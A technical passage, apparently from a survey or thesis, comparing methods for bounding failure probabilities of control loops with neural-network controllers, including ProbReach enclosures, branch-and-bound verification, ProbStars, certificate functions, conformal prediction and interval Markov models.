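The jump condition is still an equation, so a solver could return "delta-sat" whenever ProbReach checks whether the jump might fail to happen. This check is unnecessary because a clock always reaches h. Only Reach and the fail formula for the last mode need the solver, so each box takes two calls at any depth. ProbReach's published algorithm doesn't include this shortcut.

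Suppose the neuron updates its command every 0.5 time units. Each period then changes x by −0.5a tanh(x), using the value of x at the start of the period. After four periods, x is at least 1 if a is at most about 0.5483, so the failure probability is 0.0120 instead of 0.0145. The sampled controller fails less often because it holds a command computed when x was larger, and so pushes harder.

The difference of 0.0025 is more than three times the width of the enclosure for the continuous controller, so verifying the continuous version of a sampled controller would give a narrow enclosure for the wrong system. Here the error is on the cautious side, but in other systems holding old commands can cause overshoot.

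### More updates and larger networks

A controller that updates ten times a second makes about 600 jumps in a minute. ProbReach's formal mode took almost three days on the psoriasis model, which has only nine jumps.

Shmarov and Zuliani's reachability formula has a separate copy of each state variable for the start and end of every mode. A plant with eight variables would have about 9,600 copies after 600 control periods. The equations determine most of them once the parameters have values, so the solver does not have to search every combination. But any imprecision in one period carries over to the next.

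The size of the network matters because solvers such as dReal work with intervals. Take a network with two neurons:

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

For every x between 0 and 1, the output is exactly 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 1 to 2 for the first neuron and 0 to 1 for the second, so it gives a range of 0 to 2 for their difference. This range is too wide because the calculation ignores that both neurons have the same input. Halving the interval of x halves the error.

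In a large network, this error multiplies from layer to layer. If a neuron has 64 inputs with weights of size 0.1, its interval can be 6.4 times as wide as each input's interval. After three such layers, the interval can be 262 times as wide. To know the command to within 0.01, the solver might have to split the inputs into intervals only 0.00004 wide, even if the real network is far less sensitive to its inputs.

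Loose bounds leave more boxes undecided, so the enclosure is wider but still correct. Tools made for neural networks have better ways to compute these bounds. For example, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks Using Branch and Bound* (Boetius et al., 2025) combines bound propagation with splitting. Adding a method like bound propagation to ProbReach's solver would probably help more than a faster computer.

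### Fresh noise at every update

Sensors usually make a new error at each reading. A run with finitely many updates has only finitely many errors, so we can give the model one random parameter per update, w1, w2 and so on, and let the controller read x + wk at update k. Nothing in the model uses wk before update k, so the probability is the same as if the system drew wk at that update.

Each update adds a dimension to the parameter space. With ten updates and each parameter's range divided into only eight pieces, there are 8¹⁰ boxes, or about 1.07 billion. At one second per box, a single core would need 34 years.

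Even then, the enclosure could be too wide to be of much use. Suppose the ten errors are uniform between 0 and 1, and the system fails when their average exceeds 0.5. A box is mixed if the average is below 0.5 at its lowest corner and above 0.5 at its highest. With each parameter's range split into eight pieces, the mixed boxes contain about 46% of the probability, so the enclosure would be about 0.46 wide. Not splitting boxes that the solver has already decided would save only about a fifth of the work.

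The statistical mode is the realistic choice because it needs no more draws for a thousand updates than for ten. It also avoids much of the trouble with large networks, because every parameter has a single value in each draw, so the network's inputs are almost exact and its interval bounds stay narrow.

The nearest precedent is Shmarov and colleagues' 2019 work on digital controllers. Those controllers are linear, but a neural network could replace them in the loop.

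### If the assumed distribution is wrong

A probability enclosure is guaranteed only for the distribution in the model file. The total variation distance between this distribution and the true one is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is at most η, the failure probabilities under the two distributions also differ by at most η, because failure is one such event.

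For the continuous neuron, with its enclosure of [0.0143, 0.0151], this gives:

| η | Interval for the true failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | [0.0133, 0.0161] |
| 0.01 | [0.0043, 0.0251] |
| 0.05 | [0, 0.0651] |

When failures are rare, even a small η can be larger than the failure probability. The bound also grows with the number of independent sensor errors. If ten errors each have a distribution within 0.001 of the assumed one, their joint distribution is within 0.01 of the assumed joint distribution. For a thousand errors, the same bound is 1, which any distribution satisfies.

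The next difficulty is finding η. Without assumptions about the shape of the true distribution, no finite number of measurements can establish that η is small. For the neuron, a weaker bound is enough. The motors that fail are exactly those with a strength below a threshold, so only an error in the cumulative distribution function matters. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, measuring 26,492 motors is enough to know this function to within 0.01 everywhere with 99% confidence, and knowing it to within 0.001 takes 2.6 million. In most models, the goal set has a more complicated shape, so this simplification doesn't apply.

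The bound η also has to cover the worst possible event, so it is usually far too pessimistic. If we know what kind of error to expect, such as a slightly wrong mean, we can get a much tighter bound with little extra computation. Whether a motor with a given strength fails does not depend on how common such motors are. The boxes the solver has already decided therefore stay decided under any other distribution of a, and we only have to recompute their probabilities.

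These are the results for the same boxes as before, with the undecided interval from 0.5625 to 0.5664:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from the original | Exact failure probability | Enclosure from the same boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0145 | [0.0143, 0.0151] |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.0266 | [0.0263, 0.0276] |
| 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.0075 | [0.0073, 0.0079] |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.108 | 0.0404 | [0.0400, 0.0415] |

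If the motors are 5% weaker than assumed, the failure probability nearly doubles. If their strength varies by a quarter more than assumed, the failure probability almost triples. These changes are large for an engineer, but much smaller than the change of about 0.1 that total variation would allow. A user can already get the boxes from ProbReach by declaring the parameter *a* as nondeterministic, as in the search for the basal insulin rate.

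Vasileva, Shmarov and Zuliani take a different approach to the same problem in *Probabilistic Reachability for Uncertain Stochastic Hybrid Systems via Gaussian Processes* (2020). They consider models in which the distribution of a random parameter depends on an unknown number, such as a mean that may lie anywhere in a range. They prove that if the density is smooth, the probability of reaching the goal is a smooth function of this number. They therefore only need to compute the probability at a few points and fit a curve through them using a Gaussian process, which also gives a confidence band around the curve.

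The points can come from sampling or from ProbReach's enclosures. For the anaesthesia model, computing 20 enclosures with a precision of 0.001 and fitting the curves took 5,067 seconds. Using 3,000 samples at each point instead took 28,579 seconds and gave a wider band. Sampling was faster than the enclosures with only 200 samples per point, taking 2,646 seconds. This version of the model has only one random parameter, which favours the enclosures.

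Between the 20 points, the band depends on how well the Gaussian process describes the curve, so it is not a guaranteed enclosure. Some of the comparisons with ordinary sampling also cannot be right. For the psoriasis model, the reported 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals from 200 samples have an average width of 0.40, but such intervals are never wider than about 0.19.

ProbReach assumes that the random parameters are independent, and none of this helps if they are not. Suppose a vehicle leaves its lane when ten gusts of wind add up to more than 10, and each gust is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the gusts are independent, the probability of leaving the lane is 0.0008. If the wind stays the same throughout the run, all ten values are equal and the probability is 0.159, about 200 times as high, even though each gust still has the assumed distribution. A modeller who suspects such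 a pattern can add a random parameter for the part of the wind that all ten gusts share.

### What the probability refers to

An enclosure for a neural controller would apply only to one set of weights, one model of the plant, one time horizon and one distribution. Retraining the network changes the weights, so the solver has to test the boxes again. Changing the horizon also changes the probability being enclosed. For the continuous neuron, the probability that x is still at least 1 falls from 0.0145 after 2 time units to 0.0009 after 3.

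The formula also treats the network as an exact function of real numbers, while a chip computes it with rounding. The rounding error is usually tiny, but it varies between updates. To account for it, the modeller would have to add an unknown error with a known bound to every command.

The same device can represent some sensor errors whose distribution is unknown. Suppose the neuron reads x + e, where the offset e is constant and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If e is nondeterministic, the closed form gives failure probabilities from 0.0124 to 0.0177. The worst case is a sensor that always reads 0.1 too low, because the motor then pushes too weakly. In this example, an offset that changes during the run cannot raise the failure probability any further. In other systems it can, for instance if it changes in step with an oscillation, and the model then needs a separate nondeterministic parameter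 for each update.

For a controller that works from camera images, even the bound on the error may be missing. A network that estimates a car's position in its lane might be accurate to a few centimetres on most roads but wrong by a metre when the sun is low and the road is wet. The error depends on the scene, which the car's differential equations do not describe. The modeller can assume that the error never exceeds 10 centimetres and compute an enclosure of the failure probability, but that enclosure gives no information about the risk when the error is larger.

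## Existing probability bounds for control loops with neural networks

Researchers bound the failure probabilities of neural networks and neural control loops in four main ways:

| Method | What is random | Kind of bound | Continuous-time nonlinear dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the input space | The network's inputs or the initial state | Certain | No; at most linear dynamics |
| Certificate functions | Noise at every step or instant | Certain, but one-sided | Yes |
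| Sampling complete runs | Anything we can draw or measure | Statistical | Yes |
| Markov models with interval probabilities | Noise at every step | Certain, or statistical if the intervals come from data | No; the model moves in discrete steps |

### Splitting the inputs of a network

The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) is the closest to ProbReach's formal mode. It bounds the probability that a network gives an unsafe output for a random input. The algorithm uses much the same loop as ProbReach, starting with one box that covers all inputs. It computes bounds on the network's output over each box and decides the box if all outputs within these bounds are safe or all are unsafe. As in ProbReach, the interval computed for the probability contains the true value throughout the run.

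The algorithm always works on the undecided boxes with the highest probability. It splits only one side of a box at a time, whereas ProbReach halves every side. The algorithm chooses the side by quickly estimating which split would tighten the output bounds most.

It uses CROWN, a bound propagation method, instead of a delta-complete solver. CROWN encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions of the input, so it can account for several neurons sharing an input. For the earlier example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x between 0 and 1, this gives the exact output of 1.

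Boxes may be infinitely long, so there is no need to cut off the tails of a distribution. The inputs may also be correlated normal variables, because an extra linear layer in front of the network can turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the enclosure can be made arbitrarily narrow if the inputs exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe have total probability zero. ProbReach needs the same condition in place of robustness. A ReLU network can violate it because a neuron outputs 0 for every negative input, which can make the network's output constant over a region. Moving the safety threshold slightly solves the problem, since a network has only finitely many such regions. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the program does not account for floating-point errors.

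The main test uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for collision avoidance in uncrewed aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The question is how often a network violates a given safety rule when its inputs are uniformly distributed. These are the enclosures on a desktop computer without a graphics processor:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
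|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

All the enclosures contain the exact rates, which come from another program, ProVe_SLR. Between one minute and one hour, the enclosures for N4,3 and N5,8 became 2.6 times narrower. This is close to what we would expect from the earlier count of boxes along a smooth boundary. With five inputs, 60 times as many boxes should make the enclosures narrower by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8.

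At that rate, narrowing the enclosure by another factor of ten would take 10,000 hours. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because ProVe_SLR took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network to compute exact rates, although on faster hardware.

### Choosing better splits

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to place the splits along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. They run the network on random inputs, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree divides the region into boxes, and CROWN checks each one, so bad samples can make the splits inefficient but cannot make the enclosure wrong.

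Their inputs are normally distributed. The comparison is with ProbStar, a method described below. "Rocket" refers to networks that control the landing of a simulated rocket, each with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. This selection includes the narrowest and widest enclosures for each type of network:

| Network | Width, Li and colleagues | Seconds | Width, ProbStar | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
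| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 0.015 | 47 | 0.063 | 316 |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | 0.076 | 386 | 0.086 | 465 |
| Rocket 1, left tilt | 0.079 | 13 | 0.357 | 117 |
| Rocket 0, right tilt | 0.652 | 34 | 0.715 | 141 |

The times are hard to compare because ProbStar ran on a CPU and the new method on a GPU. The best result is also for ACAS Xu 1-6, the network Li and colleagues used to choose the best of 250 combinations of settings.

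They report that plain branch and bound timed out after two hours on every ACAS Xu network, and give no enclosures for it. But such an algorithm has a valid enclosure at any time, so a timeout means only that it had not met its stopping condition. A second experiment, on versions of the networks with tanh neurons, is more informative. Both methods ran on the same hardware for at most 30 minutes. Plain branch and bound reached enclosure widths of 0.016 to 0.232, and the new method reached 0.014 to 0.078.

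All these enclosures are wide because the experiments stop when no single undecided box has a probability above a limit, which was 0.00001 for ACAS Xu. An enclosure 0.076 wide can still contain more than 7,600 undecided boxes. The paper also claims that the algorithm can reach any requested width, but leaves out the condition on flat regions.

Even a narrow enclosure here would not bound the risk of a crash, because the rocket networks' safety rules each apply to a single decision. For example, a rocket leaning to one side must steer back. A landing consists of many decisions, and each one changes the state in which the next is made.

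### Following a linear plant through the loop

ProbStars can follow a complete control loop if the plant is linear. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar by a centre c, a matrix V, linear inequalities Cα ≤ d and a normal distribution for the vector α. The ProbStar represents the states c + Vα for all α that satisfy the inequalities, and its probability is the probability that an α drawn from this distribution satisfies them.

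A linear plant changes only c and V. A ReLU neuron is linear as long as its input keeps the same sign. If the sign can differ within a ProbStar, the method splits the ProbStar in two and adds one inequality to each part. For example, if a neuron's input is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the positive part has probability 0.841 and the negative part 0.159. After the last step, the failure probability is the total probability of the unsafe parts.

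*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that applies this to networks with piecewise-linear neurons and linear plants. Its applications include adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Users can also ask about the order of events, for instance whether a car always recovers a safe distance within a given number of steps. The tool has handled linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, though these tests covered the plant analysis, not large neural controllers.

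As in ProbReach, all the randomness comes from values drawn at the start. The calculation can follow every part exactly, but the number of parts can multiply at each step. If each step split every part into ten, one part would become ten billion after ten steps. The approximate version discards parts whose probability is below a threshold and returns a lower and an upper bound.

The probabilities described as "exact" depend on numerical integration, because the probability of a region bounded by several slanted planes generally has no closed form. They are also computed for a truncated normal input distribution, which gives inputs beyond the cutoff zero probability. ProbReach keeps the full distribution and accounts for its tails in the upper bound.

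### Certificate functions for noise at every step

A certificate function bounds the failure probability without following individual runs. Let V be a function of the state that is never negative and is at least B in every unsafe state. Suppose that, from any safe state, the expected value of V after one step is at most c higher than its current value. Then

probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps ≤ (V(x0) + cN) / B

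The bound follows from stopping each run when it fails or completes N steps. The expected value of V at that point is at most V(x0) + cN. Failed runs contribute at least B times the probability of failure to this expected value, so that probability is at most (V(x0) + cN)/B.

Suppose a tanh neuron changes a position x by −tanh(x) at every step, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then pushes it up or down. The system starts at 0 and fails if x reaches 2 or −2 within 100 steps. For this system, the expected increase is largest at x = 0 or extremely close to it, which makes c easy to calculate:

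| V(x) | c | B | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 4 | 0.25 |
| x⁴ | 0.0003 | 16 | 0.0019 |
| x⁸ | 0.00000105 | 256 | 0.0000004 |

All three bounds are correct, but the exact probability is much smaller than any of them. A tight bound depends on finding a good function, which is difficult when the state has several dimensions.

For this reason, researchers often use a second neural network as the certificate. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), training makes the bound as small as possible on a sample of states. A solver then checks the condition for every state. If it finds a state that violates the condition, that state is added to the sample and training continues. The network is a valid certificate only after the solver confirms that the condition holds everywhere.

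The amount of computation does not grow with the number of steps, because the condition concerns only one step. In the example, 200 steps would double the bound. ProbReach would need one random parameter for every noise value, and even ten parameters would be too many for its formal mode.

Certificates also work in continuous time. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) considers stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts at every instant. The aim is to train a certificate, alone or together with a neural controller, that guarantees a chosen minimum probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe region.

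*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) combines two functions: a quadratic one, V, near the equilibrium, and a neural one, W, over a larger region. A run that starts at x0 stays in the larger region and converges with a probability of at least

(1 − c1/c2) (1 − W(x0)/β2)

Here c1 and c2 are two levels of V, and β2 is the value of W at the edge of the larger region. If c1/c2 is 0.01 and W(x0)/β2 is 0.05, the bound is about 0.94. The bound is 0 at the edge, even if almost every run from there converges. A low bound can therefore come from either a dangerous starting point or a poor certificate. ProbReach's enclosure distinguishes these cases because it bounds the probability from both above and below.

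Changing the controller can invalidate the condition in states where the new controller acts differently. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after the system changes.

### Sampling complete runs

The easiest way to estimate a failure probability is to run the loop many times and count the failures. The network's size affects only the time per run, and the dynamics can be anything we can simulate or measure.

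Some methods combine sampling with formal verification. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), the initial state is random with an unknown distribution. A verifier checks whether the system stays safe for K steps from each of N sampled initial states. The share of safe samples estimates the probability that the system stays safe for K steps, and the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality bounds the error. Estimating this probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes 26,492 initial states. ProbReach's statistical mode has a similar design.

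Conformal prediction instead produces a region that should contain the next run. It works like this:

1. Predict the path of the system.
2. Make n calibration runs, and give each one a score, such as its greatest distance from the predicted path.
3. For a permitted error of α, sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Draw a band of that width around the predicted path.

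If the next run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, it stays inside the band with probability at least 1 − α. If the band does not touch the unsafe states, the failure probability is therefore at most α. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

*Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) uses 100 calibration runs to compute 90% intervals for a nonlinear system under neural control. With α = 0.1, the method uses the 91st smallest of the 100 scores. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the whole task of reaching a target and avoiding obstacles, with random initial states and disturbances.

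The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets we might have drawn. For a single set of 100 runs, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore adds a second number, δ, an upper limit on the chance of drawing a calibration set with coverage below 1 − α.

A guarantee for each time step is also weaker than one for the whole run. If an interval contains the state with 99% probability at each of 50 steps, the chance that a run leaves it at least once could be up to 50%. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) therefore gives a bound for the entire trajectory. The bound uses a learned model of the plant and combines the share of initial states that pass verification with the probability that the model's predictions are accurate enough.

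The proof assumes that the conformal guarantee holds for every fixed initial state. This is a strong assumption, because ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over initial states. Without it, we can still get a bound that is only slightly weaker. For example, if 98% of initial states pass and the predictions hold with 95% probability, multiplying the two gives a lower bound of 0.931 with the assumption, while adding the chances of failure, 0.02 and 0.05, gives 0.93 without it.

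### Markov models with interval probabilities

Interval Markov decision processes are the cell-based models described earlier, with a range for each transition probability. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this construction for discrete-time systems. A fixed controller leaves no decisions to make, so the model becomes an interval Markov chain. To include a neural controller, we need bounds on its output over every cell.

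With the neuron from the certificate example, one step without noise takes any x in the cell from 0.9 to 1.1 to x − tanh(x), which is between 0.184 and 0.300. With noise, the probability of landing above 0.4 is 0.015 from the lower end of the cell and 0.157 from the upper end, so the model stores the interval [0.015, 0.157].

If we instead bound x and tanh(x) separately, the difference could be anywhere from 0.099 to 0.384. The stored interval then becomes [0.001, 0.435], although neither the neuron nor the cell has changed. Tighter bounds on the network and smaller cells both narrow the interval, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

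The errors also build up over time. If the chance of failing at each step is between 0 and 0.001, the chance of failing within 100 steps is between 0 and 0.095, and the lower bound stays at 0 however many steps there are.

Such zeros can come from the construction itself. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers systems whose noise distribution is unknown and computes the intervals from sampled runs. One of its procedures enlarges the set of reachable states using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the dynamics change between neighbouring states. The enlarged set can include transitions that never occurred in the data, and the interval for such a transition starts at 0. Because the intervals come from data, the final guarantee is statistical, even if the calculations on the finished model are exact.

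### How much sampling error do certain bounds remove?

Two arguments for guaranteed bounds are that they have no sampling error and that they can cover failures too rare to appear in any practical number of runs. The results reported for networks with several inputs give little support to either argument.

After an hour, the enclosure for N4,3 was 0.63 percentage points wide. About 9,400 random inputs would give a 99% confidence interval of the same width. Each input takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a desktop computer could process all 9,400 in less than a second. To limit the chance that the interval is wrong to one in a billion, the conservative Chernoff-Hoeffding formula requires about 1.1 million inputs, which would still take only seconds.

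For the rocket networks, sampling looks even better. The widest enclosure has a width of 0.652, which is no more precise than a 99% interval from 25 samples. Li and colleagues start each rocket calculation with 9,000 samples, 6,750 of them from the input distribution. Those 6,750 alone would give a 99% interval about 0.04 wide, half the width of the narrowest guaranteed enclosure for these networks.

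Guaranteed bounds should have an advantage over sampling when failures are rare. To show with 99% confidence that a failure probability is below one in a billion, plain sampling would need 4.6 billion runs without a failure. But the lowest upper bound in the ACAS Xu table is 0.29%, nearly twice the exact rate. Splitting can handle rare failures when few parameters are random, as ProbReach did for its thermostat with one random temperature. With five or nine inputs, the total probability of the undecided boxes is still far larger than the probability of a rare failure.

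Certificates do better than plain sampling here. With x⁸ as the certificate, a few lines of algebra prove that the failure probability is below 0.0000004. Plain sampling would need about 11 million runs without a failure to establish the same limit with 99% confidence. But the system in this example has only one state variable and one neuron, and the search for a good certificate may fail for a realistic loop.

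### Errors in the model

An error in the model can easily be larger than the sampling error that a guaranteed bound removes. Suppose the real input distribution for N4,3 is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of uniform. The one-hour enclosure must then widen from 1.12–1.75% to 0.12–2.75%. This is about as wide as the enclosure after ten seconds, so most of the precision gained in the rest of the hour is lost.

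Very small bounds are even more sensitive to the assumed noise distribution. In the certificate example, suppose that a rare disturbance moves the system by 3 once in a million steps on average. The failure probability over 100 steps is then about 0.0001, which is about 240 times the bound that x⁸ guarantees for normal noise. A recording of 100,000 steps of real noise would have only about a 10% chance of including one of these disturbances.

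For controllers that work from camera images, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) criticises abstraction-based guarantees for depending on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution.

Sampling from a simulator is subject to all of these errors too, because the simulator uses the same model. Only runs of the real system avoid them, and these are expensive. If 100 real runs all succeed, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is below 4.5%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 4,600 runs without a failure.

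Those runs must also use the controller we want to assess. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* points out that its guarantee applies to the distribution of the data, which depends on the controller used to collect them. Retraining the network changes which states the system visits, so the guarantee from the old runs no longer applies.

We can also use real data to bound the model error and then apply a formal method to the model with that error included. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the uncertainty in models of continuous-time nonlinear control loops, and studies stability and safety under that bound.

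If the model error stays within such a bound with probability at least 1 − α, and the probability that some error within the bound leads to failure is at most p, then the real failure probability is at most α + p. For a constant error, ProbReach could compute p by treating the error as a nondeterministic parameter. The value of p should be the upper end of the enclosure for the whole, unsplit range of errors, because the real error may depend on the random parameters.

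With n calibration runs, conformal prediction can guarantee an α no smaller than 1/(n + 1). For 100 runs this is about 0.01, so reducing p from 0.001 to 0.000001 would lower the sum α + p only from about 0.011 to 0.010.
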